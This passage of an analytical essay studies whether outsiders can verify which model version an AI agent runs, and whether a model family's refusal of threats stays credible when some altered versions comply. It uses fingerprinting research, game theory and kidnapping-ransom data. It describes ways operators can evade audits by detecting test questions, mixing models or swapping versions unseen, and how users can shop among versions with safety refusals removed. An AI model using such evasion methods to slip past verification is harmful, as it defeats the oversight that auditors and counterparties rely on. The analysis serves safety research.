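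Some services also return the probability the model gave to each word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that these probabilities can be used to detect a single step of fine-tuning with one word of output per request, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. An operator who doesn't want this scrutiny can stop returning the probabilities.

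Private instructions are a bigger obstacle, because an agent that negotiates for a company will almost always have some. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites experiments from *AgentProv* (2026) in which hidden instructions made the tests of Gao and Zhu reject honest models 67% and 53% of the time. *API-TAIL* had the same problem with an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions, flagging it in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones. A "different" result from a company's agent may therefore mean only that the company gave it instructions.

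*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a test meant to distinguish changes of model from changes of settings. With 80 queries, the test flagged 78% of cases in which the service ran a different base model and only 8% of those with a slightly different randomness setting. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model had more or less time to reason.

### Fingerprints identify the family

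Another approach is to identify a model by its fingerprint, a distinctive pattern of behaviour. Parikh asked models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same answer to most requests, but each has a few unusual answers that it repeats, such as "petrichor" where others give "lavender". From forty answers, Parikh could pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases, compared with 1.1% by guessing. Instructions from the operator lowered the accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

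Parikh then checked 96 commercial endpoints, and 92 matched their advertised model more closely than any other. One endpoint advertised as Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. A second test compared each endpoint with other providers' copies of the same model and flagged 22 as different. Of those 22, 18 still matched their advertised model, so an endpoint can be recognisable as a particular model but behave differently from other copies of it. The method always chooses the closest model on its list, so it would probably identify an altered version that isn't on the list as the original.

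*KBF* (2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge to detect substituted models. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests with no false alarms, and found that 7 of 28 endpoints run by unofficial resellers were inconsistent with the advertised models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) also found resellers whose answers differed from the official ones. These studies are mostly about sellers who substitute a different, often cheaper, model. A version with its refusals removed probably retains nearly all of the original's factual knowledge, so questions about facts could easily fail to detect it.

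Some fingerprints are designed to survive changes to the model. The one in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) still worked after further training and compression, with almost no false positives among about 700 suspect models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used the internal patterns associated with refusal to assign all 76 altered models it tested to the correct one of six families. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) used only models' answers, testing whether a model's answers resembled those of a possible parent more than unrelated models' answers did. On two collections with over 600 models in total, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it labelled as derived were labelled correctly.

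Even text that someone has already published may be enough to show that the model behind it derives from another. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the correlation between a model's behaviour and the order of its training examples. A developer who knows that order could test whether, say, a social media bot runs on a derivative of its model.

As Zhu and colleagues point out, fingerprinting has the opposite aim to testing whether a service runs the exact original. A developer who wants to prove that someone is using its model needs a mark that remains after fine-tuning. But a mark that the original shares with every altered version cannot distinguish between them. *Stemma* (2026) accordingly defines two models as related if they are identical or one derives from the other. A threatener who finds such a mark learns the model's family, and so which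 versions it could be, but not whether this one will give in.

Ordinary writing style is not a reliable way to tell versions apart either. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish between two models in the same family by their text. In one comparison between Llama models, the classifiers were right 57–69% of the time, depending on which features of the text they used, compared with 50% for guessing.

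### Versions that imitate the original

Many altered versions are easy to identify. Fafuła sent six sensitive prompts to each model as a check. The originals refused all or nearly all of them, and the altered versions refused at most one in six. A counterparty could identify such versions in a couple of minutes, but the check would tell it little about how they respond to threats.

An operator can try to pass off an altered version as the original by recognising likely test questions and answering only those with the original, a tactic Cai and colleagues describe for providers who substitute one model for another. This defeats any check that uses a known list of questions, including standard benchmarks, questions about the model's identity and published fingerprint prompts. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates that in a fairness audit of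 400 questions, a provider could hide a small violation by changing just two answers. It proposes a protocol that prevents the provider from knowing which questions belong to the audit.

Fingerprints have a poor record against hosts determined to hide where their model came from. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) found that ten recent schemes all failed against such a host. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) showed that a weaker model tuned to imitate a stronger one can pass representative fingerprint checks, although it cannot match the stronger model on every possible question. That limit is little help in detecting an altered version, because it depends on the imitator being less capable. An altered version normally has the same size and structure as the original and already behaves like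 it in most respects.

Tests that use ordinary, unpredictable questions are harder to evade, because the operator cannot easily tell the questions from normal traffic. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to be hard to spot in this way, but they did not try it against an operator who knew how it worked. An operator can also escape notice by mixing, which means using the substitute model for only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues applied Gao's method to a service that took a fifth of its answers from a compressed model, it flagged the service no more often than it would flag an honest one. They concluded in 2025 that no software-only method reliably catches a determined operator. *API-TAIL* has since made mixing much easier to detect, but the substitutes in its tests were ordinary models that had not been trained to imitate the original.

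An altered version could answer every ordinary question exactly as the original would and differ only when someone threatens it. The operator could also switch versions at that moment. Only a test that includes threats could reveal either, and an operator might learn to tell test threats from real ones.

### What a threatener and an honest partner can learn

An honest partner usually wants to know whether it is dealing with the original model. Suppose a supplier has read published tests of a model and wants to confirm that it is negotiating with that model. The supplier can openly ask for a few hundred answers and, if the relationship lasts, watch for changes from month to month. It has to be careful if the answers differ from the original's, because the cause may be only private instructions or a compressed copy, and it could lose a good customer. The customer could also hand over its weight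 files so that the supplier could check their hash. But a genuine file doesn't show that the customer's machine is running it, and the operator would have to provide a different kind of proof for that.

A threatener cares less about the model's name than about what the agent will do when threatened. Testing the published versions in private is only partly informative, because the target may run unpublished weights or have private instructions. The threatener may also be able to get very few answers from the target itself. It can question a public customer-service agent at length under a false name, but asking 200 unrelated questions in a private negotiation would look odd.

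The threatener could instead skip identification and try a small threat first. The reply is direct evidence about behaviour, though an agent that holds out over $10 may not hold out over $10,000. An agent that would give in also benefits from looking like one that refuses, so refusing a small threat is weak evidence that the agent would refuse a larger one. Giving in is stronger evidence that the agent is compliant, because most targets have nothing to gain from seeming easy to threaten. A threatener can therefore identify some compliant versions with reasonable confidence, but an agent that would refuse has trouble showing that it isn't bluffing.

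## Is a family's refusal only as credible as its most compliant version?

An agent that would refuse a threat has trouble proving it, so a threatener may judge it by the family it comes from. If one version gives in to threats, the threatener usually still has reason to take the family's refusal seriously, because a failed threat leaves the threatener worse off, so it matters how many versions give in. For safety refusals, though, it is roughly right that a single compliant version leaves no reason to take the family's refusal seriously.

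### When the asker picks the version

Someone who wants help making a weapon can choose among the versions. If 99 out of 100 refuse, the user can still get an answer from the hundredth and loses only the time spent trying the others. The user doesn't need to know which version to look for. If ten versions each comply with a tenth of requests of some kind, independently of one another, a user who puts one such request to all ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

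Removing refusal often makes a model worse at other things, so the version that matters most is the one that gives the most useful help, which may not be the most compliant one. A version that agrees to everything but gets the chemistry wrong adds little danger. The original model's refusals may still stop people who ask on impulse or don't know about altered versions, but they won't stop a determined user.

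Choice works differently for threats. A threatener that could see which version each target runs would threaten only the agents that give in, because it would lose 20 in the threat game for each refuser it threatened. The refusers would be as safe as if the compliant versions did not exist.

The exception is a target with several agents that can each pay. Suppose a company runs five such agents, and each has an independent 5% chance of running a version that gives in to threats. Threatening one of them would lose the threatener 14 on average. But if the threatener can send a single threat to all five, it needs only one to pay. The chance that at least one will is about 23%, so the threatener gains about 7 on average. In this case the most compliant agent decides the outcome, and the company could protect itself by letting only one agent make payments.

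### When the threatener cannot choose

Usually a threatener cannot see which version it is facing. It gains 100 if the target gives in and loses 20 if the target refuses. If a proportion q of the agents it might meet would give in, its average gain from a threat is

100q − 20(1 − q).

The threat is worth making only if this is more than zero, which means q has to be above the threat threshold, q* = 1/6, or about 17%.

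Suppose 10% of the versions are compliant. Out of ten targets, the threatener gains 100 from the one that gives in and loses 180 on the nine that refuse. That is an average loss of 8 per threat, so it does better to threaten nobody. The compliant versions benefit too, because the refusers make the whole group unprofitable to threaten. At 20%, the threatener gains 200 from two targets and loses 160 on the other eight, an average gain of 4 per threat. It now threatens everyone, and refusers end at −150, compared with −100 for those that give in.

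A family's refusal therefore protects every member completely while the share of compliant versions is below the threshold and protects none once it is above, rather than losing value gradually as compliant versions spread. Operators also have little reason to keep the share below the threshold. While it is below, nobody makes threats, so an operator loses nothing by running a compliant version. Once it is above, an operator saves 50 per threat by running one, and doing so raises the share further.

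The same calculation applies if each version gives in only some of the time. A threatener can expect to gain as much from a family in which every version gives in to a fifth of threats as from one in which a fifth of the versions always give in, even though no version in the first family is more compliant than the others.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the threatener gains G when the target gives in and loses C when it refuses, then

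q* = C / (G + C).

With a prize of 1,000 and the same cost of 20, the threshold falls to about 2%, so roughly one compliant agent in fifty is enough to expose all the others. The target need not be rich for the prize to be this large, because it could pay 100 ten times before it stops.

If a threatener loses nothing when the target refuses, the threshold is zero and the pessimistic view is right, because any chance that the target will give in makes the threat worthwhile. This could be nearly true of a thief who has copied a company's files and threatens to publish them, since publishing takes a few minutes and may add little risk. It could also be true of someone who sends the same empty threat to a million agents. But an empty threat doesn't harm an agent that refuses, so it matters less that refusal fails to deter it.

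Some threateners gain from carrying out the threat, such as a thief who might be able to sell the files to a competitor. They have a reason to make the threat even if every version in the family refuses.

### When the threatener can test first

Suppose a threatener has a test that flags 80% of the versions that would give in and wrongly flags 10% of those that would refuse. These figures are hypothetical, because researchers have mostly built identification tests to detect changes in the model rather than willingness to give in.

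Suppose 10 of 100 targets would give in. The test flags 8 of those 10, and also 9 of the 90 that would refuse. Of the 17 flagged targets, 47% would give in, far above the threshold of 17%. If the threatener threatens only those 17, it collects 800 and loses 180, for a profit of 620, or 6.2 for each target tested. Threatening all 100 would lose money.

The table shows the results for other compliant shares. The last two columns assume that the threatener does whatever pays best.

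| Compliant share | Gain per target from threatening everyone | Gain per target from threatening only those flagged | Refuser's average loss without the test | Refuser's average loss with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −18.8 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −14 | 2.1 | 0 | 15 |
| 10% | −8 | 6.2 | 0 | 15 |
| 20% | 4 | 14.4 | 150 | 15 |
| 50% | 40 | 39 | 150 | 150 |

The test lowers the compliant share above which threats are worthwhile from 17% to about 2.4%. In a family between those two figures, a refuser who was safe before now has a one-in-ten chance of being flagged and threatened. In a family where 20% would give in, the test spares nine out of ten refusers a threat they would otherwise have received. Once the compliant share passes about 47%, the threatener does best to threaten even the targets that pass the test, so the test makes no difference.

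A refuser's risk of being threatened depends most on how often the test mistakes it for a compliant version. If that never happened, the threatener would leave refusers alone until the compliant share was high enough to make threatening unflagged targets worthwhile too. Testing also has a price, and at a compliant share of 10%, a threatener would pay at most 6.2 per target for this test. In an acausal threat, the threatener cannot test its target at all.

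### Which versions count, and how much

The compliant share in these calculations is a share of encounters rather than of published versions, because people use some versions far more than others. Suppose 1,000 agents run some member of a family, and 40 of them would give in. If a threatener picked agents at random, it would meet one that gives in 4% of the time, regardless of how many published versions give in.

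Threateners, however, look for agents that control something valuable rather than picking at random. If 100 of the 1,000 agents negotiate contracts, and 25 of those run a version fine-tuned for sales that gives in easily, the relevant share for someone threatening negotiators is 25%. The family is then safe from a threatener that targets whichever agent it meets but exposed to one that looks for negotiators. A few publishers account for most downloads of altered versions, so how a handful of popular versions behave could greatly affect the true figure.

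The amount a threatener can gain also matters. If 20% of agents would give in but each would hand over only 50, the threatener loses 6 per threat on average. A compliant version run at home for writing fiction adds little to the incentive to make threats, because it has nothing to hand over.

A threatener also has to act on its own estimate of the compliant share, which may be wrong. For a single threat, only its average estimate matters. If it thinks the share is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, it makes the threat, just as it would if it knew the share was 20%. If the true share is 5%, it loses 14 per threat and may eventually stop, but by then every refuser it has threatened has lost 150. Someone planning thousands of threats might start making them even with a lower estimate, because the first few replies would show whether to continue. News reports about thousands of "uncensored" models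 could therefore put refusers at risk if threateners wrongly assume that a model without safety refusals will also give in to threats.

### A theorem in which the weakest type decides

A recent result in economics seems to support the pessimistic view. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies people who offer contracts that they may later be tempted to break. Some are more tempted than others, and only they know how much. Li proves that, under certain conditions, everyone ends up with the terms that the least trustworthy person would get if the other side knew how tempted she was. This holds whether untrustworthy people are common or extremely rare.

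Li's main example is a loan. A borrower offers an interest rate, and an investor then decides how much to lend. Each dollar lent is worth two dollars to the borrower. She can repay with interest or default. If she defaults, a court gives her assets to the investor. A borrower with few assets has little to lose by defaulting, so her promise to repay a large loan is not credible.

Here, one unit in Li's model stands for a million dollars. If the investor knows that a borrower has at least $750,000 in assets, she offers 50% interest, borrows $500,000 and gains $250,000. If he knows that she has only $100,000, she can credibly offer at most about 9%. She borrows about $92,000 and gains about $83,000.

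Now suppose the investor cannot see a borrower's assets but knows that 80% of borrowers are rich. One possible outcome is that rich and poor borrowers both offer 50%. The investor allows for defaults and lends $200,000. A rich borrower repays $300,000 and gains $100,000. A poor one defaults, loses her $100,000 in assets and gains $300,000. Both do better than the $83,000 that a borrower known to be poor would get. The poor benefit here from the credibility of the rich, much as compliant versions benefit from refusers in the threat game.

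Li rules this outcome out with the Intuitive Criterion, Cho and Kreps's 1987 rule for interpreting unexpected offers. Suppose someone makes an unexpected offer. If one kind of person would lose by making it, whatever the other side concluded from it, while another kind could gain, the other side should assume that the offer didn't come from the first kind.

In the loan example, the unexpected offer is an interest rate just under 20%. If the investor were sure of repayment, he would lend slightly less than $200,000 at that rate. A rich borrower would then gain about $160,000, well above her $100,000, because she would pay so much less interest. A poor borrower plans to default, so a lower interest rate doesn't help her, and the slightly smaller loan leaves her worse off. The investor should therefore conclude that anyone offering this rate is rich. But then every rich borrower prefers to offer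 it, so the arrangement in which everybody offers 50% can't last.

The same reasoning rules out every arrangement in which some borrowers repay and others default on the same terms. The rich also cannot settle on a better offer, because if it brought larger loans than the poor could otherwise get, the poor would copy it and default. The only remaining outcome is that everyone offers about 9%. A borrower with $750,000 then gains $83,000, a third of what she would gain if she could prove what she owns.

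If Li's result applied to threats, a single version that gives in would destroy the whole family's credibility, however small the compliant share. But the proof depends on two features that the threat game lacks. The borrower makes an offer first and the investor learns from it, whereas the target of a threat has made no offer when the threatener decides. The proof also requires contract terms that can be made cheaper. The rich borrower separates herself from the poor one by cutting an interest rate that only she intends to pay, and a refuser has no comparable term to cut.

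Temptation also arises at a different point than in Li's model, where getting the large loan she wants tempts the borrower to default. The target of a threat wants to be left alone, and nothing tempts it to give in while it is. Compliant versions can therefore keep benefiting from the refusers at a compliant share of 10%, because no better offer breaks up the arrangement. The theorem is a better guide to promises, such as an agent's promise to pay a supplier on delivery, though even there it concerns differences in how much promisers would lose by breaking their word.

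Even in the setting Li models, the result depends on the rule for choosing between possible outcomes. Without the Intuitive Criterion, many other outcomes survive, including one at 50% interest that is better for the rich borrower, the poor borrower and the investor than the one the criterion selects. Li also notes the opposite result in earlier models of long-running business relationships, where private information about commitment does affect the contract. Li suggests that either the repeated dealings or the way those models select an outcome could explain the difference.

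Li's result has a consequence for disclosure that doesn't carry over to threats either. If a rating agency sorts borrowers into bands, every borrower gets the terms suited to the weakest one in its band, so a rating helps only if it puts some borrowers in a band without the weakest. A less exact sorting would help in the threat game. Suppose 20% of a family's agents would give in, and someone publicly sorts them into two equal groups with compliant shares of 5% and 35%. The threatener would leave the first group alone even though it still contains compliant versions.

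Uncertainty about who will refuse can even help refusal work. *Negotiating with terrorists* (Arin, Feess and Reich, 2011) cites a 1988 model by Lapan and Sandler in which a government's policy of never negotiating can succeed when terrorists don't know what kind of government they face. The model requires that terrorists gain from an attack only if negotiations follow. Whether this is true of real hostage-takers is one of the main points of dispute over whether refusing to pay them works.

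### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

Kidnapping provides real data on groups that declare a policy of refusal while some of their members pay. Since 1973, the United States has had a policy of making no concessions to terrorists who hold hostages. But Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, describes many payments and exchanges that happened anyway. Families and employers paid ransoms, other governments released prisoners to free Americans, and in the 1980s the US government itself secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. *Paying terrorist ransoms*, a review of 20 countries, found that public statements about ransoms differed significantly from private practice.

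Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested whether concessions lead to more kidnappings. They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with a partly overlapping group of ten countries that reportedly paid ransoms, including France, Germany and Italy. Jenkins reports how often hostage-takers obtained concessions in each case:

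| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries reported to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers of Americans obtained concessions slightly more often than kidnappers of people from countries known for paying. The declared US policy of refusing concessions poorly predicted how often kidnappers obtained them, perhaps because the figures include concessions by other governments.

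Brandt and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the rate of kidnappings and find when it changed. They concluded that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978. This supports the idea that the compliant share matters. If a few payments made refusal worthless, keeping concessions at about 10% rather than 20% should have made little difference.

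The finding compares the actual number of kidnappings of Americans with the number the model predicts if the United States had conceded more often, so it doesn't mean that kidnappings fell. Other studies that looked at who was kidnapped found no such benefit. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) collected public information on 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Jenkins reports a similar conclusion from a 2015 study by Loertscher and Milton at West Point, who found that jihadist groups often seized people because of where they happened to be.

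These totals are weak evidence against deterrence because they aren't adjusted for how many people from each country were living or working in dangerous places. If far more Americans than Italians were within reach of kidnappers, the risk to each American could have been lower despite the totals. Brandt and colleagues' result also has a weakness, because concessions and kidnappings could both have risen from a common cause, such as a stronger kidnapping group in a region where many Europeans work. Jenkins thinks such circumstances need a closer look.

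The evidence is more consistent on what happens after the kidnapping. New America found that 81% of jihadist groups' hostages from the European Union outside Britain went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Loertscher and Milton found that these groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones. Jihadists' hostility towards the United States probably explains part of the gap. In New America's data, 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths came after France began to take a harder line in 2010, though it didn't stop paying ransoms altogether.

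This looks like the threat game above the threshold. If kidnappers seize Westerners without checking their nationality, whether kidnapping is profitable depends on the chance of payment across all Westerners. Citizens of countries that refuse to pay then face the same risk of capture as other Westerners, and a worse outcome once captured. An agent that refuses to give in to threats would be in a similar position if threateners could not tell it from the compliant members of its family.

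But there is some evidence that hostage-takers distinguish between countries. In 2011, Arin and colleagues analyzed 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges between 1978 and 2005, and found no statistically significant effect of negotiating in the rest of the world on the number of attacks in a given country. This could mean that hostage-takers judge each government separately, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

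The same researchers' conclusions about concessions changed with their method. In the 2011 version, more negotiation was associated with more terrorism, and failed negotiations appeared to do more harm than successful ones. In monthly data, terrorism rose after more negotiation in Iraq and Lebanon but fell in Colombia. In *Negotiating with Terrorists* (2019), Arin, Feess and colleagues analysed nearly the same events with a model that allowed the effect to change direction. Higher rates of successful negotiation were associated with more terrorism up to a rate of about 20%, and tended to be associated with less beyond that.

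That turning point is close to the threat game's 17% only by coincidence, because the 17% comes from invented payoffs. In the game, a higher compliant share always makes threats more profitable. The 2019 result is the opposite at high rates, so it is evidence against applying the simple game to hostage-taking without changes.

Later work hasn't settled the dispute. Noronha (2024), in *Rethinking U.S. Hostage Policy in Gaza and Beyond*, argues that American concessions rewarded hostage-taking, and cites a decade in which incidents of hostile governments and terrorist groups taking Americans rose by 175%. The rise alone doesn't show that concessions caused it. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a study that compared attacks by two jihadist groups in West Africa between 2017 and 2023 and found that ransom payments led to more or worse attacks in some cases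 but not others.

Jenkins gives several reasons why a declared policy of refusal might not deter kidnappers. They may not have heard of it, or may not believe it, especially when they suspect that a reported rescue was a secret deal. They may also get what they want without payment, since holding an American brings publicity and influence. In the threat game, a refusal then does them little harm, or even leaves them better off, so a low compliant share cannot deter them.

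Kidnappers can also choose whom to ask for money. Of 356 Americans in a database of kidnappings from 1970 to 2016, unknown perpetrators took 118. Jenkins thinks the perpetrators were mostly criminals after cash, who didn't care whether a government or a family paid. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas turned to companies, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. For these kidnappers, whether the crime was worthwhile did depend on the most willing payer, as with the company whose five agents could all make payments.

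Governments have also tried to stop private ransom payments, with disputed results. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon write in *Ransom Kidnapping* that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may affect how long victims are held and how many die. Jenkins says that bans in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect.

Jenkins found that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups did the most to reduce kidnappings. In the United States, victims' families routinely paid ransoms, yet ordinary kidnapping for ransom stayed rare because the kidnappers were likely to go to prison. Likewise, in the threat game, if the expected loss from a refused threat rises from 20 to 100, the threshold rises from 17% to 50%, and a model family can contain many more versions that comply before threatening it becomes worthwhile. Prison deters more strongly than a loss that follows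 only refused threats, because kidnappers can also be caught after collecting the ransom.

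## Does a promise to run the refusing version deter anyone if the version can be swapped unseen?

Operators decide which version each agent runs, so the compliant share depends on their choices. An operator that wants to discourage threats might announce that its agent runs a version known to refuse them. If the operator can swap versions unseen, it can leave the announcement in place and run a version that gives in.

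A promise to run the refusing version gives threateners no new reason to hold back if the operator can secretly swap it for another. Threateners who already expect refusal may still leave the operator alone, but the operator cannot create that expectation by announcing a version, and a few stray threats can be enough to destroy it.

### What one program can know about another

Tennenholtz's programs could read each other's full text. Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when they can't. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent, which is a list of the programs the opponent might be running, with a probability for each. At one extreme, the belief puts 100% on the program the opponent is running. At the other, the belief is the same whichever program the opponent runs, so it doesn't help identify that program. A threatener that knows only the model family is close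 to the second extreme. It might believe that 90% of the versions refuse and 10% give in, whichever one the target is running.

Deterrence depends on whether a player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent believes. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always do this. More precisely, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action the player might prefer, there must be a second program that takes that action when it receives that belief and looks the same to the opponent as the first.

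In the threat game, the target's action is its policy for dealing with a threat. The target has undetectable deviations if, for every version it might run, there are a version that refuses and a version that gives in that the threatener can't tell apart. Fine-tuning an open-weight model can produce such pairs when the threatener sees only the model family, and private instructions may produce them without changing the weights. The threatener has undetectable deviations if the target can't tell beforehand whether the threatener plans to make a threat.

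Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria are exactly those of the ordinary game, in which nobody can read any programs. An equilibrium is a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only its own, and it is pure if nobody randomises. The proof starts with a player that could do better with a different action, given what the opponent is doing. That player can swap in a lookalike program that takes this action. The opponent's belief stays the same, so it acts as before and the player gains. The original choices were therefore not an equilibrium.

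Unseen swapping removes the cooperation that readable programs made possible in the prisoner's dilemma, because each player can replace a cooperating program with a defecting one that looks the same. The threat game is different because successful extortion and successful refusal are both pure equilibria of the ordinary game. The threatener does best to make the threat if the target will give in, and to stay away if the target will refuse. In both cases, the target can't do better by changing its policy while the threatener's stays the same.

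Deterrence can still occur when the threatener cannot see which version is running, but the target can no longer create it by showing its policy first, because the threatener's belief is the same whichever version is running. If the threatener expects the target to give in, it will still threaten an operator that has installed the refusing version, and that operator will lose 150 instead of 100.

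Tennenholtz's result already implied that extortion can survive full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues show that it can also survive any lesser degree, because each player can submit a program that ignores what it learns.

Partial information about an opponent can still make cooperation possible. Duclaux and colleagues simulated prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed set of eight programs, varying how much information each program received about its opponent and how much confidence it required before cooperating. When cooperation required 80% confidence, full cooperation became possible once the signal removed 48% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was running, but not at 47%. When it required 50% confidence, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough, and when it required certainty, full transparency was necessary. But the players had to choose from the eight programs, so they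 could not build a custom lookalike, as someone with published weights can.

### One stray threat in a hundred

An operator gains nothing by keeping its promise while no threat arrives. Even a rare stray threat, made by mistake or by someone who threatens everyone, gives it a reason to break the promise. Suppose the probability of a stray threat is 1%. An operator that secretly runs a version that gives in loses 1 on average (1% of 100), while one that keeps its promise loses 1.5 (1% of 150). Breaking the promise saves 0.5, and no one can see it happen. If more than one in six operators break their promise to save that 0.5, the compliant share passes the threat threshold and each of them loses 100.

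An operator won't swap if making and running the second version costs more than the small saving of 0.5. It may also expect that paying once will bring further demands. If each payment leads to another demand with probability r, a target that always pays loses 100/(1 − r) in total, which is more than 150 once r is above one-third. If refusing ends the matter, refusal is then cheaper even after a threat has been made, so the operator has no reason to swap and doesn't need to make a promise.

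### When the threatener sees the version imperfectly

If the version can be swapped unseen, the threatener cannot observe which one is running. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of committing first. By that result, even an inspection that is right 99% of the time would not preserve the advantage.

*An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) uses a market with two firms. The leader chooses how much to produce, and then the follower chooses its own output. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

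| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader produces a normal amount | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the follower sees the leader's output, the leader produces a lot, the follower produces little, and the leader gets 2. Now suppose the follower sees the wrong output 1% of the time. A follower that is certain the leader produces a lot will dismiss any contrary observation as an error and produce little anyway. The leader can then secretly produce the normal amount and get 3. The follower can therefore never be certain that the leader produces a lot, and in the only pure equilibrium both produce the normal amount and the leader gets 1. Li compares this loss of the leader's advantage with the theorem about borrowers, where it is caused by hidden commitment power rather than noisy observation.

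The threat game differs from this market because the operator gains nothing by swapping versions when the threatener stays away. A threatener who is certain of refusal also ignores readings that suggest otherwise, but an operator that swaps versions still gets 0, whereas Bagwell's leader raises its payoff from 2 to 3 by deviating. Refusal therefore remains a pure equilibrium despite the noise. Once stray threats make the swap worth 0.5, refusal is no longer a pure equilibrium, because the operator gains by deviating, as the leader does in the market.

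General results may therefore not apply here. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) finds that a little noise in observing commitments generally leaves at least one of the outcomes predicted without noise approximately intact. However, this result depends on generic payoffs, which have no special coincidences. The threat game's payoffs are not generic, because without a threat the operator gets exactly 0 with either version.

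### Equilibria with some cheating

Bagwell's conclusion depends on players not randomising. Van Damme and Hurkens showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that when the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the market example with 1% noise, the leader chooses high output 99% of the time. The follower believes any observation of high output. When it sees normal output, it can't tell whether the leader has cheated or the observation is wrong, and it produces little about half the time. The leader gets 1.99 on average, almost the full 2.

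The threat game has a similar equilibrium if stray threats arrive 1% of the time and the threatener's reading of the version is 99% accurate. About one operator in 500 runs a version that gives in. When the reading indicates such a version, the threatener deliberately threatens about one time in 200. This added risk is just enough to offset the 0.5 an operator would save by swapping.

Whether people would end up in such an equilibrium is less clear. Van Damme and Hurkens gave a theory of equilibrium selection that favours it. Oechssler and Schlag instead modelled large populations of players who gradually adopt whatever has been working:

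- When the share of each strategy changes smoothly with its success, the equilibrium without a leader's advantage is stable, and it continues to attract a substantial range of starting points even as the noise becomes tiny. Under the most common rule of this kind, play near the mixed equilibrium circles around it without settling.
- When a finite population learns by imitation or simple best replies, with rare random experiments, it spends almost all its time without the advantage if it is large enough. With 1% noise, more than 100 players in each role are enough.
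- When players always move towards the best reply to the exact current mix of strategies, the leader's advantage survives from almost any starting point if the noise is small. Oechssler and Schlag consider this rule somewhat unrealistic because it requires so much information.

The published version, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2000), concludes that almost all the learning processes it studied can lead to the loss of the advantage, and that many lead only to that outcome. These results are for the market game, where cheating is much more tempting than in the threat game, so they probably overstate how quickly operators would abandon refusal.

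### The experiment with envelopes

People in a laboratory did not behave as Bagwell's argument predicts. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin play a game like the market example for money. Half moved first and half moved second, and nobody met the same opponent twice. A first mover earned 4.80 marks by committing if the second mover accommodated, and 3.20 if both played the ordinary equilibrium. First movers were tempted not to commit, because they could earn 6.40 if the second mover believed they had committed.

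In the noisy sessions, the first mover wrote a choice on a sticker and put it inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The second mover had to decide before opening the envelope. Huck and Müller later ran a longer session with 22 more participants. The table shows how many first movers committed.

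| Accuracy of the message | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99%, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

At 90% accuracy, most first movers did not commit at first, as Bagwell's argument predicts, but then learned to. Second movers mostly acted as if the message were accurate. When it indicated a commitment, they failed to accommodate in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), compared with 10.4% when the message was always accurate. Once first movers noticed this, they gained by committing. Huck and Müller found the results for experienced players broadly consistent with the mixed equilibrium, though they had few observations of how second movers reacted to a message indicating no commitment.

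The participants in the 99% session encountered little noise, because only one of its 100 messages was false. More importantly, the errors happened by chance. The first movers could not write a false message themselves or change the sticker after the second mover had read the envelope. An operator who can swap versions unseen can announce one version and run another, or pass an inspection honestly and swap afterwards. The experiment is encouraging about slightly unreliable inspections, but it is not evidence that people would trust a promise without any inspection.

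### How much chance of discovery is enough?

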